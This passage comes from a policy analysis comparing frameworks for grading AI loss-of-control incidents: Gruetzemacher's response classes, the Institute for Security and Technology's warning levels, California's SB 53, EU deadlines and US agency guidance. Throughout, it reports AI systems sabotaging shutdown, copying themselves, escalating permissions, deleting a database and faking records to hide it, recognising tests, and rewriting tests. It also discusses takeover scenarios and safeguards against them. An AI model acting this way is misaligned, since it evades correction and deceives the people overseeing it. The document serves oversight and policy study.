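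If one of the agents were working against its operators, reopening quickly could let it adapt and try again. For adversarial cases, Gruetzemacher therefore recommends escalating in steps. Responders first isolate particular systems, then disrupt networks, and finally shut down infrastructure, with progressively more senior officials authorising each step. They keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The idea of escalating in steps comes from nuclear strategy, where each step up an escalation ladder signals resolve to an enemy. Gruetzemacher's steps are meant more to keep the response proportionate and ensure that the right people approve it.

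Circuit-breakers would also be politically easier to adopt than preparations to cut off a country's networks on official orders. Governments and companies could install circuit-breakers now, since they resemble safety devices that people already accept. Preparing for a network cutoff would require the kind of legal powers that governments reserve for national security.

Gruetzemacher considers automatic circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, because one false alarm could cause a catastrophe. The exception is an incident that has already damaged people's ability to respond, for which an automatic shutdown with an extremely high threshold might make sense. Gruetzemacher also wants every circuit-breaker to "fail safe", meaning that it disconnects the systems if it breaks or someone tampers with it. This is sensible for a trading agent, but disconnecting an AI system that balances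 a power grid could be more dangerous than leaving it running.

Slow capture fits the accidental branch badly. Gruetzemacher justifies circuit-breakers by arguing that accidental dynamics stop once people separate the systems. That is true of a cascade, but slow capture takes years and has no sudden spike to trip a circuit-breaker. Disconnecting the AI systems would not restore the skills people had lost, and it would remove services they could no longer provide for themselves. They would need retraining and a gradual handover, which is neither a circuit-breaker nor a rung on a ladder.

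### Permanent loss with people still alive

Gruetzemacher's top grade requires only that people can never regain control, while Apollo's requires maximal harm. Under Gruetzemacher's top grade, people may survive but live under an arrangement they dislike and cannot change.

This broader view has precedents. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that some experts consider both the marginalisation and the extinction of humanity credible outcomes. An earlier edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), says that an irreversible loss of control of some systems "is not necessarily catastrophic".

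The hypothetical AI system that nobody could ever remove from the internet fits neither of Apollo's two higher grades, but it also has a clear place on Gruetzemacher's scale. It belongs at Level 1 because the loss is impossible to reverse, and its fairly modest annual cost doesn't affect the grade.

However, the top grade is no longer necessarily the worst outcome. Level 1 ranks that permanent nuisance above an incident in which people regain control only through a shutdown that kills a hundred million of them, though almost anybody would prefer the nuisance. Gruetzemacher chose the Safety Report's definition partly because it limits the subject to catastrophic and existential risks, but accepts that some permanent losses will not be catastrophic. The classes can't separate mild permanent losses from terrible ones, because they grade the response that restores control, and no response can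 do that after a permanent loss. A government using this scale would need a separate measure of harm.

Calling control impossible to regain also means predicting that nothing people try will ever work. Extinction would confirm that prediction, but any survivors might still find a way to regain control. Officials who wrongly judged an incident irreversible might give up on a response that could have worked. Gruetzemacher reduces this danger somewhat by placing Class 2 incidents at or near the border with impossible ones, and by suggesting that containment might delay a permanent loss even when it doesn't stop the system. During an incident, it would be safer to assume that control can still be regained.

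### Moving a scenario from impossible to extremely costly

Whether people can regain control depends on the world as well as on the AI system. Suppose an AI system seizes enough robots to run its own power stations and data centres. It no longer needs people, so they can't stop it by refusing to work. But if the robots' hardware needed a regular cryptographic code from a site that people still controlled, people could disable the robots by withholding the code. People might suffer terribly in the meantime, but they could regain control. In Gruetzemacher's terms, the code requirement changes regaining control from impossible to extremely costly.

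Gruetzemacher calls this resilience to impossible scenarios. The method is to assume that people have already lost control, list what must remain true for them to regain it, and build safeguards that keep those things true. Besides the codes for robots, Gruetzemacher suggests giving every large power system a physical off switch that no cyberattack can bypass, and requiring more than one person on site to restart the system. Regulators could also monitor equipment used to engineer dangerous organisms, since many takeover scenarios depend on it.

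The claim rests on work at RAND, an American research organisation. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose building defences on limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. In their main example, two people exchange messages while a superintelligent AI system tries to read them. Vermeer and Heitzenrater add defences as they assume greater abilities for the system, ending with a one-time pad. The pad is a random key, as long as the message, that the two people use once and discard. Without the key, every possible message of that length fits the intercepted text equally well, so extra computing power does not help.

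The system could still persuade somebody to hand over the key, so Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose requiring several people to approve sensitive actions. If a system had a one-in-ten chance of persuading any given guard, and the chances were independent, it would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of persuading all three guards. The chances may not be independent, though, since an argument or threat that works on one guard may well work on the others. Vermeer and Heitzenrater present the whole approach as a hypothesis and do not promise a perfect defence.

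*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more sceptical. It points out that human attackers have already defeated some of the proposed safeguards; the Stuxnet computer worm, for instance, infected machines with no internet connection. Securing weapons, water, food, vehicles and power stations would be an enormous task that took years, and an AI system might develop quickly in that time. It might also invent weapons nobody had thought to guard against. The reply still supports trying, because these defences would also protect against people who misuse AI.

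Gruetzemacher's claim is convincing for individual routes to permanent loss. Requiring human permission for a robot to run closes off one such route, however intelligent the system controlling the robot, as long as the permission mechanism holds. It is much harder to show that an entire scenario has become recoverable, because the list of conditions would have to be complete. A single omission could prevent people from regaining control. Gruetzemacher wants experts to keep revising the list but is unsure which organisation could manage the work. Many of the measures would also do little unless countries adopted them worldwide, so resilience is probably harder politically than Gruetzemacher suggests.

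Gruetzemacher also wants governments to make shutdowns easier to survive by improving food and medicine supplies and backup power. Officials are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they expect the harm to be manageable. This might also deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, because it would have more reason to believe that people would go through with a shutdown. Deterrence would have no effect when control is lost by accident, because no system is choosing whether to take over.

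### Choosing a class during an incident

Gruetzemacher defines a Class 1 incident as one that merits nontrivial restrictions on infrastructure. This is a reasonable way to sort incidents afterwards, but it does not help a responder decide whether to impose restrictions, because the responder has to judge whether they are merited before classifying the incident.

Gruetzemacher proposes that each class of response have a damage threshold, roughly equal to the damage the response itself would cause. For example, if disconnecting a region's networks would cost $50 billion, responders should do it once the incident's damage passes about $50 billion. This avoids the circularity, because people can estimate damage without first deciding on a response. But Gruetzemacher gives no actual figures for the thresholds, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control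 Incidents* notes that the safety frameworks companies have published also lack clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response.

The rule is also wrong if "damage" means harm already done. Suppose an incident has cost $1 billion but has a 10% chance of causing another $1 trillion in losses. The expected further loss is $100 billion, so a $50 billion shutdown that would reliably prevent it is worthwhile, even though the damage so far is far below the threshold. If another incident has already cost $60 billion but is ending by itself, a shutdown would only add to the losses. Responders need to compare the cost of a shutdown with the harm it would prevent. Gruetzemacher comes closer to this when discussing Class 2, where the *threat* from the incident must exceed the cost of the shutdown.

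Even with this correction, an incident's class depends partly on the country where it happens. A country with ample backup power can shut down its grid with less disruption than one without, so the same incident could be Class 2 in the first country and not in the second. This is reasonable for planning a response, but it makes the classes a poor basis for comparing incidents between countries or over time.

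Responders may also not know whether an incident is adversarial. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND in which current and former officials, researchers and others played senior members of the US government. The players learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was responsible. Those who suspected China wanted to prepare for further Chinese aggression, while an attack by a rogue AI agent would have called for rapid cooperation with China. The players thought doing both would be very hard.

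A game week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, but the agents' motives were still unknown, so the players could not say whether the case was adversarial or accidental in Gruetzemacher's sense. They asked for a way to tell accidents from intentional attacks. They also identified some steps that would make sense whatever the cause, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Role-playing exercises cannot show how a real government would behave, but these do show that knowledge of intent may arrive too late to guide the first response.

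In one type of accident in the framework, emergent autonomous dynamics, the systems' combined behaviour resembles an adversary's, although none of them has a strategy. Gruetzemacher accepts that the accident and attack branches can overlap, and lists the lack of guidance on telling them apart as a limitation. The advice on circuit-breakers partly addresses this. After one trips, systems should restart in a restricted "safe mode" until responders have verified that the threat is gone. If responders began every unclear case this way, they could act quickly without assuming that the cause was an accident. Treating an accident as an attack would prolong an outage, but that is probably a less serious error than letting a hostile system resume its work.

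Safe mode depends on verification, however, and Gruetzemacher leaves both detection and verification out of the framework. Gruetzemacher suggests in a footnote that both may in many cases be easier for catastrophic incidents than for less extreme ones, and says that a response should still work when detection and verification work poorly. That is plausible for a circuit-breaker that trips on a simple reading, such as the number of transactions per second. It is much less plausible for escalation, in which responders must verify that the threat is gone before they relax any measure. Class 2 requires extremely high confidence before anyone acts, and Gruetzemacher concedes that responders may not reach it quickly. Gruetzemacher suggests that responders may need protocols that make Class 2 the default if they can't contact the people in charge of infrastructure. Such protocols would allow the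 most destructive response when responders had the least information.

Gruetzemacher expects AI developers to be best placed to notice trouble early. Without major new regulation, they are probably the only ones who could stop an adversarial incident before it escalates beyond Class 0. Gruetzemacher therefore wants them to write their own incident plans, with internal circuit-breakers and procedures for reporting worrying behaviour.

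## The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes a scale for recognising approaching loss of control, whereas Apollo Research and Gruetzemacher grade incidents that somebody has already noticed. Its report *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, February 2026) defines loss of control as a state in which an AI system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. The warning levels run from Level 0, where nobody has seen any sign of this, to Level 5, where attempts at correction fail and harm occurs on a large scale.

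Most of the scale grades the state of the evidence across the whole field of AI rather than the seriousness of a single event. Similarly, a forest fire-danger sign can read "extreme" when nothing is burning.

### Indicators and indications

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrowed their method from intelligence agencies, which call it indications and warning. American analysts developed it after the Second World War to anticipate events such as missile launches and troop deployments. Analysts list what an enemy would probably do before attacking, watch for those actions, and prepare responses. An indicator is an item on the list, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. For example, "the enemy moves field hospitals to the border" could be an indicator, and a satellite photograph of the tents would be an indication.

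For AI, an indicator is a behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control. An indication is a documented case of that behaviour, in a laboratory or in real use. The institute chose seven indicators after four closed meetings in 2025 with AI companies, researchers and policy experts.

| Indicator | What the AI system does | An example the authors give |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend while appearing to comply | In tests, models that expected to be replaced sometimes copied themselves to another server or deleted their successors |
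| Manipulation | Exploits people who are easy to influence, or settings with weak oversight | In an experiment, models learned to target vulnerable users even when these were only 2% of the total |
| Deception | Systematically creates false beliefs in people | Training rewarded models for answers that were confident but misleading |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 test runs |
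| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, permissions, data or human help beyond its limits | None |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a wrong goal that happened to work in training | A game-playing agent that had always found coins at the right-hand end of a level ignored coins in the middle and kept going right |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less truthful or less safe | Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley found that models may lose safety properties after deployment |

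The method has less evidence behind it in AI than in military intelligence. Analysts know from past wars what armies tend to do before they attack, but nobody has observed a loss of control as severe as the one the institute defines. The seven indicators are therefore informed guesses about what would precede such a loss. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that AI systems could also get out of control in ways nobody has foreseen.

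### The evidence in early 2026

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues matched eleven cases to the seven indicators but did not assign a warning level to any indicator. They also declined to say which level the field as a whole had reached, because they considered that question beyond the scope of their research.

Most of the cases come from experiments. In the most striking case from production, a coding agent deleted a company's live database in 2025, the kind of failure Apollo Research grades as a deviation. According to the institute, the agent had been told explicitly and repeatedly to change nothing. After deleting the database, it created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss and falsely claimed nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this case as deception, self-preservation and scheming.

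They state that all seven indicators have appeared in experiments, academic research or production, but they don't label any of the eleven cases as unauthorised resource acquisition. This is partly a matter of labelling. A model that copies itself to an outside server has arguably acquired a resource without permission, as did OpenAI's GPT-4 when, in a test, it claimed to have poor eyesight to get a gig worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. In *Something Mysterious Is Happening*, a blog post from the same day, Tkeshelashvili (2026) writes more cautiously that "some of" the indicators have appeared.

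A clearer case followed in April. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) reviewed Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a model and what it found. The model had searched for login credentials, escalated its permissions and accessed resources that were intentionally unavailable to it. They matched its behaviour to five of the seven indicators but did not give it a warning level either. Anthropic reported that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions and that the final model was "greatly improved".

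Some of the matches in the February report are loose. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure AI-written code as goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 files. But they also explain that models inherit such flaws from the public code they train on, and a model can imitate flawed code without having a wrong goal. They treat hidden reasoning as self-preservation, although a model can leave out its reasoning without trying to avoid shutdown. One of the two papers they cite for this found that models struggle to evade monitors when a task requires them to reason step by step. Loose matches affect the warning level, which depends partly on how many indicators coincide in one case.

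### Levels 0 to 5

| Level | Name and colour | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline, white | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1 | Low, green | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium, yellow | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | High, orange | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system; or indications that become more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
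| 4 | Severe, red | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm; or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5 | Emergency, black | Fundamentally compromised controls, ineffective correction and harm at scale; or a system that has pursued misaligned goals by itself, with effects that cascade through connected systems or critical infrastructure |

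Tkeshelashvili and colleagues refer to five warning levels but list six, probably because they don't count Level 0, where there is nothing to warn about.

At the lower levels, the grade depends on where and how often people have seen a behaviour, and hardly at all on how much harm it did. An alarming result from a single laboratory belongs at Level 1, while one harmless lapse in a customer's chatbot is enough for Level 2. The levels also include no time limit, so it is unclear how the field could ever move back down. Officials can lower a terrorism threat level when a threat recedes, but these levels depend on past observations, so on a literal reading the field can never return to Level 0.

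The distinction between research and production is less clear than the levels suggest. Anthropic observed the most worrying behaviour in Mythos Preview while monitoring the model's use inside the company, which was neither a controlled test nor a public release. The distinction is also unclear for the agents that broke out of tests and reached real systems in 2026.

The institute did not say which level applied in early 2026, but by its own reading of the database deletion, the field had reached at least Level 3 by the time the report came out. The deletion was an isolated production incident, which is enough for Level 2. It also showed three indicators in one system, and two are enough for Level 3.

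The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, which has UK government funding, recorded more than 300 reported incidents in July, almost double the number in June. These included systems lying to users and ignoring instructions. Three hundred reports in a month are hard to describe as isolated. It is harder to say whether they are "widespread", as Level 4 requires, because the institute gives no figure for that word and the count doesn't show how many people used AI systems without trouble. Reports can also increase because more people are looking for incidents.

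### When the conditions for Level 4 disagree

Level 4 combines four criteria: how common incidents are, how many indicators appear together in a single case, whether a system conceals what it is doing, and whether it has caused measurable harm. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues separate them with semicolons and do not say whether a situation must meet all of them or only one.

Suppose an AI system that controls a hospital's equipment kills 50 patients and hides the fault, and nothing like it has happened elsewhere. If Level 4 requires all four conditions, this case falls short because it is not widespread. It might count only as an isolated production incident at Level 2, where the label "medium" would be far too mild for 50 deaths.

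If one condition is enough, the deleted database puts the entire field at "severe". The incident meets three of the four conditions, because it showed three indicators, involved concealment and caused measurable harm. A common but trivial habit, such as coding agents cheating on tests, might also put the field at "severe". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues probably did not intend this reading, since they describe the database incident as "isolated and quickly contained". A warning level that rose to "severe" after one such incident would also soon lose its meaning.

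Level 4 has an alternative condition, that systems actively undermine safety mechanisms, which doesn't specify that the behaviour must occur in production. The o3 model's sabotage of its shutdown mechanism could arguably meet this condition. But it happened in a controlled experiment, and findings confined to experiments belong at Level 1, so it is unclear which level applies.

Verma offers a simpler test for separating Level 3 from Level 4 in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the authors. At Level 3 people could, in theory, still reverse the situation, while at Level 4 that ability may start to break down. A note on the scale itself sets a sharper threshold, beyond which people cannot return the systems to a safe state "without destructive measures". This is close to Gruetzemacher's category of control that is extremely costly to regain.

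Reversibility would be a sensible basis for the border, but the four conditions don't measure it. If thousands of incidents come from a fault in one company's model, the company might correct them all with a single update. By contrast, the imaginary agent that lies dormant in a dozen countries is a single, harmless case, but it might be very hard to remove.

A single AI system can put the whole field at Level 5 if its misaligned actions spread through critical infrastructure. The field could therefore go from Level 1 to Level 5 within hours, even though the levels are numbered in sequence.

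The confusion may come from the scales that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used as models. The United Kingdom's terrorism threat levels, the World Health Organization's pandemic phases and the US military's DEFCON readiness levels all describe a general situation. The US government's Cyber Incident Severity Schema, which they also used, grades individual incidents.

Two separate ratings would work better than one, with the first tracking how common each indicator is across the field and the second grading the harm and reversibility of each incident. Together they would show the hospital deaths as rare and severe, and cheating on tests as common and mild.

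### What the exercises found

The institute designed the colours mainly to help technical experts communicate with officials. Its working group suspected that policymakers knew little about loss of control, so the institute ran two tabletop exercises, in which people act out their responses to an imaginary crisis. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the exercises revealed a real gap in knowledge and perception of the consequences, but give no measurements of it.

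The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington in April 2025. Participants played the CIA, the State Department, the Chinese government and others, and received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. The scenario then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had developed artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities. The teams had to decide what to believe and how forcefully to respond. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it. The organisers concluded that current models of crisis response may not suit such fast and ambiguous threats.

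The exercise is limited evidence about policymakers in general, because the players were attending a symposium on emerging technology and the organisation that suspected a gap also wrote the scenario. But it does illustrate a limit of the warning levels. The teams needed to know whether one incident at one company was real, and they could not have learned that from a colour-coded level for the whole field.

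### Whether detection has kept pace

Any warning level reflects only what people have observed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give the example of a system that distributes humanitarian aid and learns to favour fast deliveries over people who are hard to reach. Where monitoring is weak, this could go unnoticed for a long time without raising the level.

Tests can miss problems too, because models sometimes recognise them as tests. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models behaved covertly less often when they were aware they were being evaluated. Verma and Tkeshelashvili report that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural evaluations. If models became better at hiding misbehaviour, researchers would record fewer indications of it, and the field could appear safer even though the danger had grown.

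For this reason, the institute wants developers to keep monitoring systems after release. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that tests before release can't be the main means of control. They recommend releasing models in stages, monitoring them live and requiring periodic reauthorisation.

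Developers moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's break-outs. But if detection still lagged behind capabilities in December 2026, as Verma argued, the true warning level may be higher than officials would infer from known incidents. A month with few reports would then be only weak evidence that systems are under control.

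## Where laws and US agencies draw the line

Governments learn about most failures of control only when a company reports them, so a reporting rule has to specify which events companies must report. The rule can depend on the harm an AI system has done or on how the system behaved, even if it harmed no one. California's 2025 law and the reporting deadlines in the EU Code of Practice depend mainly on harm, though each makes an exception for one kind of dangerous behaviour. A 2025 US Senate bill and guidance that three federal agencies published in October 2026 depend on behaviour.

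Unlike Apollo Research, none of them sorts incidents into named grades. But the two sets of deadlines work as rough scales, because companies must report some incidents sooner than others.

### Loss of control in California's SB 53

Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, these developers must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event qualify:

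- Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or unauthorised changes to them or removal of them, results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk", which the law defines separately, materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and does so in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

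The law does not define loss of control or give developers a reason to prefer one definition over another. A broken arm counts as the bodily injury it requires, but the developer has to decide whether a loss of control caused it. A developer that used the 2026 Safety Report's definition would report only cases in which regaining control was extremely costly or impossible, which would exclude almost everything that has happened so far. A developer that used the European wording would report far more.

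The requirement of actual injury was added by an amendment, which, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". This makes the rule easier to apply and spares the state many reports about trivial lapses. It also means that an agent that copies itself onto servers in a dozen countries and then lies dormant is not a reportable loss of control, because it has injured nobody. The category for weights does not cover it either, for the same reason.

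### Fifty people or a billion dollars

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The model must also have done at least one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or the equivalent of a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

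An earlier draft set the number of people at 100 instead of 50, with the same dollar threshold of $1 billion, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

California's dollar figure is close to Apollo's lower boundary of $1.4 billion, but California counts people separately instead of converting deaths into dollars, which makes its test much stricter for deadly incidents. Suppose an AI system evades its developer's control and kills 51 people without damaging any property. The harm is catastrophic under California's test but a deviation on Apollo's scale, whether a grader values each life at Posner's $50,000 or at the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million.

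California's definition of damage is also narrower than Apollo's. The harm must come from a single incident, and another analysis for the California State Assembly notes that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. Of Apollo's two least costly scenarios, the self-copying system that steals $3 billion probably meets the California test, since it commits theft on its own and the victims lose property. The email assistant that gradually makes millions of people anxious probably doesn't, because its effects build up over years and the estimate consists of medical bills. Apollo's formula ranks the assistant above the self-copying system, so for these two scenarios the California test seems closer to most people's idea of losing control.

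However, a developer must report any loss of control that injures somebody, and the deadline is the same no matter how many people are hurt. For reporting, the numerical test matters mainly when nobody is hurt but property losses exceed $1 billion, and when a developer has to judge how serious a model's deception is. The test also determines which risks large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must address in their published safety frameworks. The law lets these companies set several tiers of thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but does not prescribe any.

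### Deception that has harmed nobody

Deception is the only category of incident that developers must report even if it has caused no harm. Lawmakers limited this category in three ways.

First, the model must use the deception against its own developer. A coding agent that lies to a customer about deleting their files does not qualify. Developers usually monitor for dangerous behaviour and can correct the model, so deceiving them threatens control more directly. But customers run many agents on their own systems, and an agent that learns to hide its actions from them may be just as hard to stop.

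Second, deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Otherwise, researchers who deliberately tempt a model to lie would create a reportable incident whenever they succeeded. But if a company is measuring how well a model writes software and finds that the model has altered the monitoring logs, the incident could qualify, because the evaluation was not designed to elicit deception.

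The last limit is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer, which has the most to lose from a report, is the first to judge whether the altered logs make an event with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses materially more likely. Reasonable engineers could disagree about that. Still, this is the only part of SB 53 that treats a small failure as a warning of a large one, which is one of the main reasons to grade incidents.

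### How fast a developer must report

A developer normally has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The shorter deadline reflects urgency more than severity, so it does not identify the worst incidents. A developer has 15 days to report an incident that killed a thousand people but is completely over, and 24 hours to report one that hurt one person slightly but could kill another tomorrow. This is sensible, because the authorities can still save the person at risk.

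The 24-hour rule also has a gap. It applies only to critical safety incidents, and a loss of control becomes one only after it has injured somebody. Suppose an AI system has locked staff out of a chemical plant's controls and the plant is likely to explode tonight. Nobody is hurt yet, so on a literal reading SB 53 doesn't require the developer to warn anyone, unless the system also deceived the developer. A responsible company would call emergency services anyway, and other laws might require it to, but a law about AI emergencies ought to cover this case.

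Both deadlines start at discovery, so they don't address slow detection. In a 2026 case that the law did not cover, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July, and the company did not notice until late September.

### The European deadlines

The EU Code of Practice defines loss of control without requiring harm, but its deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend mostly on harm. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report such incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines for a first report from companies that sign it. These deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

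| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including removal of the model's weights by the model itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

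The Code's reporting deadlines are better explained by whether an event can spread than by how severe it is. Severity fits the bottom two rows, where a death must be reported sooner than an injury. But a company has twice as long to report a death as to report a theft of its model's weights. Grid operators and security teams elsewhere can use an early warning to protect themselves, whereas nobody can reverse a death. The order is closer to Apollo's idea of persistence than to its idea of severity.

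The Code's main exception to its focus on harm is a model removing its own weights. If a model copied its weights to an outside server and then did nothing, the company would have to report it within five days, even though nobody had been injured. In California, the company would have to report the same event only if it met the conditions for deception. The European rule seems better here, because an escaped copy may be far harder to find by the time it injures someone.

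The rule may not cover every kind of self-copying. An agent consists of a model and the software that connects it to tools. It could copy only the software, and the copy would still send its requests to the developer's servers, so no weights would leave them. The developer could stop such a copy by refusing its requests, but couldn't stop a model running on somebody else's machines that way, so the two cases deserve different treatment.

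The table has no separate row for loss of control, so no deadline applies if an agent resists shutdown but causes none of the outcomes listed.

### A bill that counts disobedience

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, sets a much lower threshold. Under its definition, a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs if an AI system acts contrary to its instructions, departs from its operators' rules, exceeds the scope they intended, changes its safety constraints without authorisation, pursues goals its makers did not intend, or subverts oversight or shutdown.

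None of these requires any harm. Under a literal reading of the bill, a chatbot that acts contrary to its instructions by writing 300 words when a user asked for 200 is a case of loss of control, and so is a system that subverts shutdown by disabling its off switch. The chatbot's behaviour would hardly count even as a deviation on Apollo's scale.

The breadth of the bill's definition of loss of control matters less than it would in a reporting law. The bill would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced systems for loss of control, among other things, and testers have good reason to record even small failures. If companies had to report every case that met the same definition within 15 days, they would send in thousands of trivial ones, and officials would struggle to find the serious ones.

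### Control incidents and near-misses

Three US federal agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* in October 2026: NIST, which sets technical standards; the NSA, an intelligence agency; and CISA, which defends civilian networks. The document sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. It followed a series of incidents in which AI systems broke out of tests. Its central term is "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI.

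In a control incident, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to limit the agent's task or preserve human oversight. The incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

The word "significant" excludes cases such as a chatbot that writes too much, but the agencies do not define it. They also count "implicit" policies, so an agent can cause an incident by breaking an unwritten rule. This is realistic because no operator can list everything an agent must not do, but it also lets companies argue afterwards that a policy never existed.

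"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in a web page or document that the agent reads. If the agent follows them and empties a bank account, the agencies treat the action as instructed and do not regard it as the primary cause of a control incident. If the agent empties the account uninstructed, it is a control incident, even though the victim loses the same amount.

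Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, defends this distinction by arguing that the two events are very different, even if they produce similar headlines. The distinction is right for finding the cause, since one event calls for better protection against attackers and the other for a better-behaved agent. It is less useful in the first hours, when responders may see only that money is disappearing. They could easily be as unsure who gave the order as the players in RAND's exercises were about who had attacked Los Angeles.

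The agencies also distinguish control incidents, which originate from an AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its data. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. An agent can also cause a control incident without hacking anything, by moving machinery, contacting strangers or making payments without permission. An event can still be a control incident if the agent exploited somebody's configuration mistake, so an operator cannot avoid the label by blaming human error.

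A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. If an agent is told to stay inside a closed test network and a firewall stops it from reaching the internet, that is probably a near-miss, although one could argue that breaking a clear rule is already an incident. If the agent gets out, looks around and leaves, it has caused a control incident but no damage. A near-miss can therefore be two steps away from harm. Hoefer argues that near-misses are worth collecting because they can reveal what nearly fails again and again, not just what failed once in an accident.

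The definition in the guidance is more carefully worded than the one in the NSA's announcement, so the guidance is the better text to follow. The announcement describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" that are outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026). An agent that switched off its monitor inside a sealed test might have no such impact, but it would clearly have compromised a measure meant to ensure oversight.

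The table applies the four texts to imaginary cases. It assumes that the systems involved are large enough for each text to cover them.

| Case | SB 53 | EU Code deadlines | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | US agencies' guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent rewrites its tests so that a broken program passes | Not reportable | None | Loss of control | Control incident only if "significant" |
| A model copies its weights to a dozen countries and lies dormant | Reportable only if it meets the deception conditions | 5 days | Loss of control | Control incident |
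| Hidden commands in a web page make an agent steal $1 million | Not reportable | Depends on whether the theft counts as a serious breach or serious harm to property | Probably loss of control | Treated as instructed |
| An agent exceeds its limits and breaks someone's arm | 15 days, if this was a loss of control; 24 hours if worse injury is imminent | 15 days, if the harm is serious | Loss of control | Control incident |

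### Severity scores left to developers

The term "control incident" does not indicate severity. It could describe anything from an unapproved purchase, which Apollo would class as a deviation, to the beginning of a global takeover. The agencies accept that control incidents vary in severity and give two factors as examples: what the agent did, and how much it affected systems inside or outside the company. They do not mention how hard the agent was to stop or whether people could undo the effects.

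They advise each developer to set its own criteria and severity scores, for near-misses as well as incidents. This lets companies start at once and adapt the scores to their own systems, but scores from different companies won't be comparable. If one company's "severity 2" means a blocked attempt to leave a test and another's means a breach of a third party's server, officials will learn very little from adding up the reports. A company might also prefer a scale that makes its own incidents look mild.

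The agencies state that some of the ten practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity, but there is no shared scale for rating severity. They list "Incident Severity Scores" as an area for future work. Until a shared scale exists, each developer has to use its own to decide which practices an incident calls for.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, announced a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants. The priorities it lists for future work include updating NIST's general guidelines on computer security incidents, improving evidence collection, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. A common severity scale is not among them.

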